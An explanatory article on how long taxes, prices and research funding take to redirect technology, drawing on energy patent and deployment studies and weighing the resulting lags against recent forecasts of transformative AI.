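# How long it takes to steer innovation, and whether short AI timelines leave time for it

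## The lag in steering technology and the time AI forecasts leave

Steering technology means deliberately changing the direction of research through money, rules, prices or persuasion. Examples include a carbon tax that pushes engineers towards cleaner engines and a grant programme for malaria drugs. Such measures take time to work because firms and scientists have to notice the new incentive and do the research, and then somebody has to build the product and sell it. In some fields this takes decades. The delay matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy before 2030. A funder who wants more AI research to go into safety needs to know whether a grant made now can have any effect by then.

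### Ideas about the direction of invention

Economists' interest in the subject goes back to John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input to production, such as labour, becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This is called induced innovation, a term that now covers any invention prompted by a change in prices, demand or policy. But Hicks's argument doesn't make clear why expensive labour should attract labour-saving inventions in particular, since a firm gains as much from saving a pound on materials as from saving a pound on wages.

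Directed technical change, a theory that Daron Acemoglu and other economists developed from the late 1990s, explains what inventors work on by what they expect to earn. The reward is larger when the goods a technology helps to make sell for a high price, and when the technology has many potential users. These two influences can conflict, because high prices favor technologies that use scarce inputs, while large markets favor technologies that use abundant ones. A tax or subsidy that changes the expected reward should therefore change what inventors work on, though how quickly it does so has to be measured.

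Differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom started from the claim that a ban on a commercially attractive technology will leak, but people have some power over how fast technologies develop and in what order. Nielsen (2024) quotes and disputes this reasoning at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. He objects that a leaky ban still helps, as a lock on a front door does, and that well-informed people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. For example, a missile shield defends a country but may also make it readier to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to accelerate included superintelligence, because he thought it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would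 defend that classification today.

The part of Bostrom's idea that matters for timing is the order in which technologies arrive. A protective technology has to be in use before the danger it protects against arrives, so a slow one can still be in time if the danger takes longer.

### Response, research and deployment

The lag in steering technology has three parts. The response lag is the time from a signal, such as a price, a grant or an accident, to a change in research effort. The research lag is the time from that effort to a usable result, and the deployment lag is the time from that result to wide use.

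Suppose the price of electricity doubles in a town full of bakeries. The firm that makes the ovens takes a year to decide that the price will stay high, then assigns two engineers to a more efficient model, which they need three years to get working. Bakers like the new oven, but ovens last fifteen years and few bakers replace one that still works, so the new model doesn't bake half of the town's bread until around year twelve.

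An economist who counted engineers would report a lag of one year. One who counted patents, as David Popp did in his estimate for energy prices, might get two or three, because firms file while the work is still going on. One who read the town's electricity meters would see almost no change for four years, then a slow decline. All three measurements are correct, but nobody can work out the twelve years from the first year alone, because how quickly a manufacturer reassigns its engineers has nothing to do with how long an oven lasts.

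Each stage also happens gradually. A few bakers buy the new oven at once, and others wait until their old one breaks. Economists represent this with a distributed lag, a statistical model that spreads the effect of one change over several later years. A reported lag of "four years" is usually the mean or median of that spread, so a good part of the effect comes after four years.

### The argument from short timelines

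A timeline, in discussions of AI, is a forecast of when a stated milestone arrives. The case against bothering to steer AI research has three premises:

1. Steering takes years to decades to work.
2. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive in the late 2020s.
3. Effects of steering that come after transformative AI do not count.

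The premises support the conclusion that an effort which starts now to steer AI research towards safety may come too late to matter. They don't establish that it will, because the second premise is itself only a "may", and how likely it is has to be judged from the forecasts. The first premise is based on fields where progress depends on building power plants or running clinical trials, and whether it holds for software is an open question.

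The third premise needs a deadline, the date after which a steering effort no longer affects the outcome. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi separates several events that people mean by timelines, including the arrival of a system with a particular capability, the moment when AI takes over AI research, and a point of no return after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Only the point of no return is a deadline in this sense, but almost all published forecasts are about capabilities.

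Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this worry in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report that language models mostly drafted under the direction of human researchers. They concede that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. They take this as a reason to hurry. Hurrying helps with a response lag, which consists largely of people making up their minds, but it helps less with a stage whose length depends on how long an experiment takes to run.

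### What the forecasters are timing

The forecasters below use more tightly defined stand-ins for transformative AI, which differ a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that April update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, moved his median (the date he thinks equally likely to prove too early or too late) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), from the news page AI Productivity. The medians had moved earlier again by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published full distributions in *Q2.5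 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, the group turned to two further milestones in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That date is the company's target rather than a forecast.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has one question on "weakly general" AI and another, with stricter criteria, on the first general AI system. The stricter one requires a single piece of software that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold.

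The latest dates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published by Katja Grace and colleagues as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and summarised by Sarma and colleagues. The median answer for when machines will outperform humans at every task, a high bar, was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires the machines to be put to work in the economy, was 2116.

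| Milestone | Forecaster | Up to August 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project, April | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | See next row |
| Automated Coder | Lifland and colleagues, August | Medians: Nov 2027 (Kokotajlo), Jan 2029 (Halstead), Jan 2030 (Lifland) | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |
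| Top-Expert-Dominating AI: automates all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, via The Indian Express | – | March 2028 (a target) |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Median Aug 2028 (July copy) | Median Sept 2027 (undated copy) |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | Median Oct 2032 (July copy) | Median Nov 2030 (undated copy) |
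| Machines that outperform humans at every task | AI researchers, via Sarma and colleagues | Median 2047 (2023 survey) | – |

Different definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts. In the researchers' survey, the medians for the two definitions are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. People who use the same definition and the same data still disagree.

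The November shift at the AI Futures Project came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps four-fifths of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. In August, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs.

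Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Their estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under half and worries that some people are overreacting. Even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

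Naam disagrees most sharply with the fast forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI to argue that the systems complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts require. This is probably the best evidence for later dates, but Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

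Recent track records favour the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is some reason to give less weight to the table's 2047 forecast, but 18 months of progress is a weak test of a forecast about every human task.

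### Why a single date misleads

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers took as a prediction for 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. A median can fall after the most likely year because AI can arrive only a little before that year but many decades after it.

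The simplest of the August models shows where the width comes from. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 4.25 \text{ doublings} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

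and that gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, about what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the answer is November 2027. With five months again but a present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, it is May 2029. No one knows these inputs well enough to choose between the three dates. (Kokotajlo's overall median in August was earlier than this model's because he also weighed other methods.)

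Median forecasts also change over time. Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and their median answer in the autumn of 2025 was October 2027. In Metaculus' June 2026 copy the median was June 2028, and in July it was August 2028. The undated copy, which must be later than June because it has more comments than the June copy, gives September 2027. A planner who treated the median as the date would have gained ten months and then lost nearly twelve. Yet the range that Metaculus printed beside the June median, November 2026 to March 2032, contains all of these dates.

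A funder can also use a distribution to estimate the chance that an effort will finish in time. An effort that starts at time *T* with a total lag of *L* can affect the outcome only if *T* + *L* falls before the deadline *D*, so the funder needs the probability that *D* is later than *T* + *L*. If the deadline is the arrival of the Automated Coder, used here only for illustration, an effort that starts in January 2027 and needs three years has an even chance of finishing in time on Lifland's August distribution and a little more than one chance in ten on Kokotajlo's. An effort that needs twenty years still has more than one chance in ten on Lifland's distribution, because he put a tenth of his probability after October 2070. If the funder had only a single forecast date of January 2030, the three-year effort would appear to finish exactly at the deadline and the twenty-year effort would appear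 to have no chance.

The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments hold back the most advanced systems, every date in the AI Futures rows moves later.

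## Energy prices and patents

Energy is a good field for measuring how long inventors take to respond to prices, because fuel prices have moved sharply since 1970 and patents record what inventors were working on and when. After the first oil crisis, the response looked almost immediate. David Popp's *Lessons From Patents* (2003) reports that inventors applied for 10 US solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

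Solar power was an extreme case. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) gives a more typical figure, based on US patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 technologies. Some of these technologies supply energy, such as solar power and fuel cells, and others save it, such as heat pumps. Popp measured each technology's patents as a share of all successful domestic applications in the same year, so that a change in patent law affecting every field would not look like a response to energy prices.

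He estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.354, meaning that if energy prices rise by 10 per cent and stay there, the energy share of patents eventually rises by about 3.5 per cent. Even a doubling of prices would raise that share by only 28 per cent, far less than the twentyfold jump in solar.

### How long "eventually" is

Popp used a distributed lag model in which inventors judge the future price of energy by looking back at past prices, and give each earlier year less weight than the one after it:

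$$P^*_t = P_t + \lambda P_{t-1} + \lambda^2 P_{t-2} + \dots$$

Here $P^*_t$ is the price that inventors expect in year *t*, and $\lambda$, which he estimated at 0.829, is the factor by which the weight shrinks with each year further back. When the price rises for good, the expected price catches up slowly, because at first most of the years that inventors look back on are still cheap ones. The first year brings a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the full effect, the second year brings $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on. The share of the effect felt after *n* years is therefore

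$$1 - 0.829^n,$$

which is 17 per cent after one year, 43 per cent after three and 61 per cent after five. It takes a little over 12 years to reach 90 per cent.

Popp's 2003 review gives a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median of 4.86, but these labels appear to be swapped. The median is the time by which half of the effect has arrived. Solving $0.829^n = 0.5$ gives $n = \ln 0.5/\ln 0.829 \approx 3.7$ years. The mean is $\lambda/(1-\lambda) = 0.829/0.171 \approx 4.8$ years. (Rounding in λ explains the small differences.) An effect with a long tail of late years should also have a mean above its median. Popp's conclusion that more than half of the effect comes within five years holds either way.

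In the model, the whole delay comes from slow changes in beliefs about prices, which would make it a response lag. Some of it must also be research time, and patent counts can't separate the two. The research time is probably short, because Popp dates each patent by its application, and inventors have good reason to apply early, since an application costs little and protects the idea from the day of filing. Dugoua and Gerarden's *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (2023) cites a survey in which inventors reported an average of less than two years of research before applying, and at least 80 per cent of patents took three years or less.

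Some of the earliest patents may have needed hardly any new research. In the 1999 working paper *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, an earlier version of the 2002 article, Popp found that patents for supplying energy responded more strongly to the current year's price than patents for saving energy did. He suggests that engineers already knew how to build many of the new energy sources, and that the crisis made those ideas worth using. A field with unused ideas can respond faster than one starting from nothing, but only until it has used them up.

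The year-by-year percentages also depend on how the model assumes the effect is spread over time. In the 1999 version, which used more technologies and different controls, Popp allowed only the current and previous year's prices to matter, so the whole effect had to arrive within about a year. He got elasticities of 0.125 and 0.462. There is good evidence for a response within years rather than decades, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 43 per cent after three years, as opposed to 30 or 60.

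### Why patenting fell before prices did

Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s. The lag model alone can't explain this. Until after 1981, inventors who judge the future by past prices should have expected energy to keep getting more expensive, and should have kept filing patents.

Popp's explanation is diminishing returns, meaning that each round of discoveries left less for the next inventor to find. His evidence is how often patents cite earlier ones. If later inventors often cite the solar patents of 1975, those patents presumably contained something useful. He found that newer energy patents were less likely to be cited than older ones, after allowing for the number of later patents that could have cited them.

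The usefulness of existing knowledge mattered more than prices did. In the 1999 version, changes in usefulness shifted patenting by 6.8 per cent in an average year, and price changes shifted it by about 3.4 per cent. Usefulness trended downward, with exceptions such as fuel cells, where it peaked around 1980. Popp also considered whether politicians had lost interest in energy research, but rejected the idea because the decline began under President Carter, when support was highest.

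The estimated elasticity depends heavily on this measure of usefulness. When Popp replaced it with a simple time trend, the estimated effect of prices on patents was negative, which is hard to believe. He takes this as proof that the measure is needed. He is probably right, because usefulness rose in some fields and fell in others, and a simple trend can't capture that. But a reader who doubts that citations are a good guide to usefulness should also doubt the estimate of 0.354.

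The lag formula describes how the effect of a price rise on research builds up if the stock of good ideas stays the same. But a price rise that draws in many inventors also depletes that stock. Because of these diminishing returns, the extra research can peak and decline before the long run arrives, even if the price never falls.

### Which inventors respond

Later studies cover more countries and agree on the direction of the effect. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied car patents in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). In the 2012 version, as Ley, Stucki and Woerter summarise it in *The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation* (2016), they used patents from 1978 to 2007 and found that carmakers did more clean innovation when fuel prices rose. Changes in fuel tax had much the same effect as changes in the full price, which matters for steering because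 governments can set fuel taxes but not the price of oil.

Ley and colleagues studied ten manufacturing industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher, an industry produced 3.4 per cent more green inventions, and the ratio of green to other inventions rose by 4.8 per cent. The 4.8 per cent figure is more comparable to Popp's 3.5 per cent, because he also measured energy patents relative to all others. The five-year average hides which year the response came in, but the effect was larger when they allowed a longer gap between prices and inventions, which fits a response that builds up over several years.

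Dugoua and Gerarden followed individual inventors instead of industries, comparing the output of 873,256 people who had patented in electricity generation with the price of natural gas. Renewable and nuclear power compete with gas. Much of their evidence comes from the shale boom, which made gas much cheaper in North America from 2009 but not elsewhere, because gas is hard to ship. When gas was 10 per cent more expensive, the average inventor who already worked on clean electricity filed patents for about 5 per cent more clean inventions the following year.

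Newcomers took longer to respond than established clean inventors. A 10 per cent rise in the gas price brought in 2.6 per cent more first-time inventors after one year and 6.2 per cent more after three. For established clean inventors, the response grew only from 5.5 to 6.4 per cent over the same period. The estimates for newcomers are less precise, but the pattern is plausible, since a firm can ask its solar engineers for more solar inventions this year, while hiring and training new engineers takes longer.

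Dugoua and Gerarden then estimated what a carbon price of $51 a tonne would do over ten years. It would raise gas prices by about 54 per cent and clean patenting by 26 per cent. Established clean inventors would produce 71 per cent of the additional patents, although they normally file only 46 per cent of clean patents. People who had patented in fields outside energy normally file about a fifth of clean patents, but they didn't respond measurably to the price.

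The likely reason is that most inventors specialise. In an average year, 30 per cent of active energy inventors had recently patented only in clean technologies, 60 per cent only in fossil fuels or in areas such as more efficient combustion and biomass, and 10 per cent in both groups. Reaching the frontier of either field takes long training, and Dugoua and Gerarden think this may keep people from switching, though they did not test it directly. If they are right, the size of the quick response depends on how many people already work in a field, and a government that wants a larger response has to start training people years earlier.

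### From the flow of patents to the stock of technology

*Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 200 papers and found that higher prices and stronger demand raised patenting in all but a few cases. But a patent count measures one year's flow of inventions, not how good the technology has become. The review also notes that the patent studies don't directly connect patents to outcomes such as lower costs.

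Patent counts can even fall while a technology gets better at cutting pollution. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors patented a lot of scrubber technology in those years, but they worked on making scrubbers cheaper to run, since a plant gained nothing by removing more than 90 per cent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 required larger cuts and let plants trade pollution permits. Scrubber patents fell after that, but the scrubbers got better at removing sulphur, and in 1995 plants installed 11 new units that removed 95 per cent or more.

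Even a flow of good inventions changes the existing stock slowly. Suppose a library has 9,000 books on engines and 1,000 on batteries, and buys 200 books a year. It has been buying mostly engine books, but from now on 150 of the 200 will be about batteries. Its purchases shift to mostly battery books within a year, but it will take 80 years for the library to have as many books on batteries as on engines.

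*Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) quantifies the slow part for US transport and electricity. In its model, a fixed number of scientists divide themselves each year between clean and dirty technologies, and each improvement builds on a technology's existing quality. Their choice depends on market size and on spillovers, meaning knowledge borrowed from other technologies. Improving dirty technologies pays better because their market is larger, but spillovers can help clean technologies catch up. Tesla's engineers, for instance, built their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car and filling the space with batteries.

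He then introduces a carbon price of $51 a tonne and a subsidy for clean innovation equivalent to a 30 per cent tax credit. According to a note to Donald's results, the quality of clean technology relative to dirty rises in the long run by 92.3 log points in transport and 98.5 in electricity, and his formula does produce changes in logarithms. That would make clean technology about 2.5 times as good, relative to dirty, as it would otherwise have been in transport, and 2.7 times in electricity. If the figures are percentages instead, relative quality nearly doubles in both sectors. Either way, it takes 83 years to get halfway to the new long-run level in transport and 97 years in electricity.

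This is consistent with the patent studies. Scientists in Donald's model change fields in the year the policy starts, which is faster than anything Popp measured, but the technology stock still takes most of a century to get halfway. The gap between current and long-run quality shrinks by a nearly constant factor each year, so, as with patents, the share of the change completed after *n* years is one minus the *n*th power of that factor. The factor is 0.829 for patents and 0.992 for the slowest part of the technology stock. The table treats each sector as if it moved at the single speed its half-life implies.

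| Years after the change | Response of energy patents | Change in clean transport technology | Change in clean electricity technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 61% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 15% | 13% |
| 50 | over 99% | 34% | 30% |

Emissions fall much sooner than the last two columns suggest. In Donald's simulation, they are 47 per cent lower in 2035 than they would have been without the policy, which starts in 2021. Much of this must come from people switching to clean technology that already exists, because a carbon price immediately makes dirty technology more expensive. Even in a version without spillovers, where clean transport never catches up, emissions in 2035 are 39 per cent lower. Popp attributes only about a third of the change in energy use after a price rise to new inventions. A policy can therefore achieve a lot before technology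 changes much, if a usable alternative is already on the market.

### Fast change or large change

Donald's main theoretical claim is that a policy can redirect technology quickly or by a large amount, but not both. A version of the model with one clean and one dirty technology shows why. Let Φ stand for the strength of spillovers, which help the laggard, and *m* for the pull of market size, which helps the leader. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of technology, and let η, which he sets at 0.5, describe how much more a field discovers when it gets more scientists. Then

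$$\text{share of the gap closed each year} = \frac{g(\Phi - m)}{1-\eta-gm}, \qquad \text{long-run effect} \propto \frac{1}{\Phi - m}.$$

The difference Φ − *m* is in the numerator of the first expression and the denominator of the second. When spillovers are strong, clean technology catches up quickly, but dirty technology then benefits from clean advances and never falls far behind. With weak spillovers, the favoured technology takes very long to overtake the old leader, but it can then build a huge lead. If Φ is below *m*, the leader's advantage reinforces itself and only a very large policy can overturn it.

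A government can't trade one kind of change for the other by designing its subsidy differently, because spillovers and market size are features of the economy. In the model, a larger subsidy brings more change at every date and leaves the half-life about the same.

Multiplying the two expressions cancels the difference Φ − *m*, so the amount of change in the first year doesn't depend on the strength of spillovers. The published figures for the full model come close to this. When Donald doubles the spillovers, the half-lives fall from 83 and 97 years to 18 and 22, and the long-run effect shrinks to about a third of its original size. But the doubling makes little difference over the first ten years. If his percentages are read as log points and the half-lives are used as in the table, clean technology gains 7 or 8 per cent on dirty in that time with normal spillovers and about 10 per cent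 with doubled ones.

### How far to trust the half-lives

The speed depends on the gap between two quantities of similar size, so a modest error in either one changes the half-life greatly. Donald estimates spillovers by counting how often patents in one field cite patents in another. If he cuts them to 60 per cent of that estimate, dirty technology is locked in and there is no half-life. If he removes only the spillovers between clean and dirty technology within the same sector, the half-lives become 224 years for transport and 199 for electricity. The elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty goods matters as much. He sets it at 1.86, an average from studies of electricity that he also applies to cars. At 2.43, the economy is locked in to dirty technology again.

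One of Donald's routine checks changes his result more than he suggests. Patent examiners add citations of their own, which may be poor evidence of what the inventor knew, so he repeated the estimate using only the applicants' citations. The slowest factor rose from 0.992 to 0.996, and he considers his conclusions largely unchanged. His main point, that the economy is not locked in, still holds, but the implied half-life doubles from about 86 years to about 173.

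Popp's diminishing returns would have the opposite effect. In an extension of the model, Donald lets ideas become harder to find as a technology advances. This works like stronger spillovers, because the leading technology has fewer easy ideas left than the lagging one. Half-lives become shorter and the long-run effect becomes smaller.

The main model's assumption that a technology never loses quality it has gained also matters. That is reasonable for an engine's efficiency, but the knowledge that inventors draw on goes out of date. For a separate statistical test, Donald assumes that patented knowledge loses 15 per cent of its value each year, which halves it in a little over four years. A stock of knowledge that lost value this fast would follow the flow of patents within a decade.

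The best evidence for the model is that it reproduces the trends of the 2010s, although Donald did not fit it to them. Over that decade, hybrid and electric vehicles rose from 2.4 to 9.8 per cent of new light vehicles in the United States, and non-fossil sources rose from 30 to 39 per cent of electricity. Without spillovers, the model wrongly predicts that both shares would fall. This is fair reason to believe that spillovers are real and strong enough to prevent lock-in. It does little to pin down the half-life, because ten years covers only about a twelfth of the transition.

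Half-lives on the scale of a century therefore seem right for energy, but the figures of 83 and 97 years could easily be off by a factor of two. They would also need adjusting for a faster field, because Donald sets the growth rate *g* at 2 per cent a year and the half-life is nearly inversely proportional to it. If the technologies improved by 20 per cent a year and everything else stayed the same, the two-technology formula would give half-lives of seven or eight years. Grubb and colleagues also regard energy as an unusually slow sector. Energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1 per cent of their turnover on research, against 10 to 15 per cent in information technology and pharmaceuticals, and a new power source has to compete with established firms that sell the same electricity.

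## From public energy research to widespread use

Governments also steer energy technology by funding research, which acts further from the market than fuel prices do. A grant pays for experiments, the experiments lead to papers, and a few of those papers help engineers invent something a company can sell. Economists have timed these steps, but they used different measures and the periods they timed overlap, so adding up their estimates doesn't give the total time.

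### From grant to paper

Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, timed the first step. He counted the journal articles on biofuels, energy efficiency, solar power and wind power that appeared between 1991 and 2011, and compared them with what rich countries' governments had spent on research into the same technology in earlier years. His model was again a distributed lag:

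$$Q_t = \beta_0 R_t + \beta_1 R_{t-1} + \beta_2 R_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_T R_{t-T} + \text{other influences}$$

Here $Q_t$ is the number of articles from a country in year *t*, $R_t$ is the government's spending that year in millions of dollars, and $\beta_s$ is the number of extra articles that a million dollars produces *s* years later. The sum of the βs is the total number of extra articles per million dollars. Unlike in Popp's model of energy prices, each lag *s* has its own coefficient, so the effect can weaken and then strengthen again.

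The main difficulty is that when a country worries about energy, its government spends more on research and journal editors also want more articles about it. Spending and publications would then rise together even if the funding had no effect. Popp therefore compared year-to-year changes rather than levels, and controlled for energy policies and for conditions specific to each country and year. He also predicted each year's budget from factors that should not influence editors, such as the government's political leaning and its spending on other energy technologies. This made a real difference only for solar power, where the estimate fell from 2.7 articles per million dollars to 2.1.

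An extra million dollars also led to about two more articles on biofuels and one on wind, but fewer than 0.2 on energy efficiency. Popp thinks his keyword search may have missed much of the efficiency research, which ranges from vehicles to server farms.

Solar spending kept producing extra articles for six years and wind spending for seven, though most of the wind articles appeared within three. For biofuels and efficiency, the effect lasted ten years and was still strong at the end. Popp's data allowed him to test at most 11 years for these two fields, so the effect may have lasted longer. He suggests that biofuel spending may have had a lasting effect because grants brought in people and equipment that stayed in the field. Lags of this size also occur outside energy. Popp cites a study by Crespi and Geuna that found a lag of six to seven years between spending and publication for university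 research in all subjects across 14 rich countries.

Larger budgets bought more articles, with little sign of diminishing returns. Even when a government doubled its spending in a single year, the number of articles per dollar held up in most fields. The articles' quality seems to have slipped, because in years when a country published 10 per cent more articles on biofuels, efficiency or wind, each one received about 1.7 per cent fewer citations. Popp did not test whether more money brings results sooner. Political support can also end before the research is finished. US public spending on energy research rose from $2.5 billion in 1975 to $7.8 billion in 1982, then fell to about $3 billion by the mid-1980s.

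### From paper to patent

Judging by citations, most energy papers never contribute to a patent. Popp matched the articles on biofuels, solar and wind in his data to the references in US patents and found that about 2 per cent had been cited. Even among the older articles, which had had more time to be cited, the share was below 10 per cent.

For articles published since 2000, the chance of a first citation by a patent was highest eight to ten years after publication. The US patent office took about five years to grant a typical patent in the sample, so the inventors must have applied about three to five years after the article came out. Popp estimates that related patent applications begin about a year after the research is funded and continue for 13 years. He finds that citations peak ten to 12 years after funding, which implies that applications peak after five to seven years. That is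 slower than the response to energy prices, half of which shows up in patent applications within about four years.

Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, calculated how old the papers cited in energy patents were when the inventor applied, using patents from around the world with application dates between 1970 and 2015. For clean energy, the average age rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight in the most recent decade. For fossil-fuel technologies, it was about 11 years.

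The eight-year average in Perrons and colleagues is longer than Popp's three to five years because it counts every citation, including those to old papers that inventors keep using, while Popp's figure is the most common wait for a paper's first citation. Inventors may not have become slower, even though the average rose from five to eight years. Clean energy was a young field in the 1980s, with few old papers to cite, and better search tools have since made old papers easier to find. The sample is also small, since only 2.8 per cent of the patents cited any paper that the researchers could trace.

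Perrons and colleagues conclude that much of the delay between a paper and a patent in energy comes before anyone has to build a plant, although people usually blame the slowness of energy innovation on the cost of plants and equipment. If they are right, software would still face a good part of the delay, even though it needs no power stations. The evidence supports this only in part, because the age of a cited paper doesn't measure how long it took to turn the paper into a device. An engineer who starts a project this year may need and cite a result from eight years ago, even though that result never held the project up.

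### From invention to widespread use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), measured how long 13 technologies took to go from invention to "widespread commercialisation". They generally dated invention to the year a prototype was first tested in a laboratory. Widespread commercialisation began when the number of units in use, or the installed capacity for power plants, first reached 20 per cent of its peak. For technologies still growing, they used the latest figure as the peak.

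| Technology and market | Invention | On the market | 20% of peak use | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light, UK | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | Over 24 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
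| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median is 32 years for all 13 technologies and 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity. The median of 32 seems to include LED lights at 24 years, although Gross and colleagues say that they had not yet reached the threshold. Leaving them out raises the median to 35.5 years.

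The car's 69 years surprised Gross and colleagues too. Americans took to cars quickly, and households had 53 million by 1954. But the population and its income kept growing, and households had 258 million vehicles by 2014, so cars reached 20 per cent of their peak late. Products that are still spreading have the opposite error, because their final peak is not yet known and they appear to reach the 20 per cent mark too early.

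The choice of cases creates a larger bias, since all 13 were successes. Someone who funds an untested idea should expect a longer wait on average, and in many cases no product. Gross and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't rely on breakthroughs to cut emissions in the coming decades, and that deploying existing low-carbon technologies matters at least as much as basic research.

Some researchers think such figures are too gloomy. Benjamin Sovacool argued in 2016 that energy transitions can be quick, citing examples such as nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in rural China. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that he was comparing transitions measured in different ways. The choice of measure makes a large difference for French nuclear power. Gross and colleagues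 counted 39 years, starting in 1941, when a British committee proposed uranium as a source of power. Yet between 1979 and 1980 alone, French nuclear capacity grew from 8.6 to 15 gigawatts. A country can move fast when it adopts a technology others have already developed, but that doesn't show how long a new idea will take.

### Why some products spread faster

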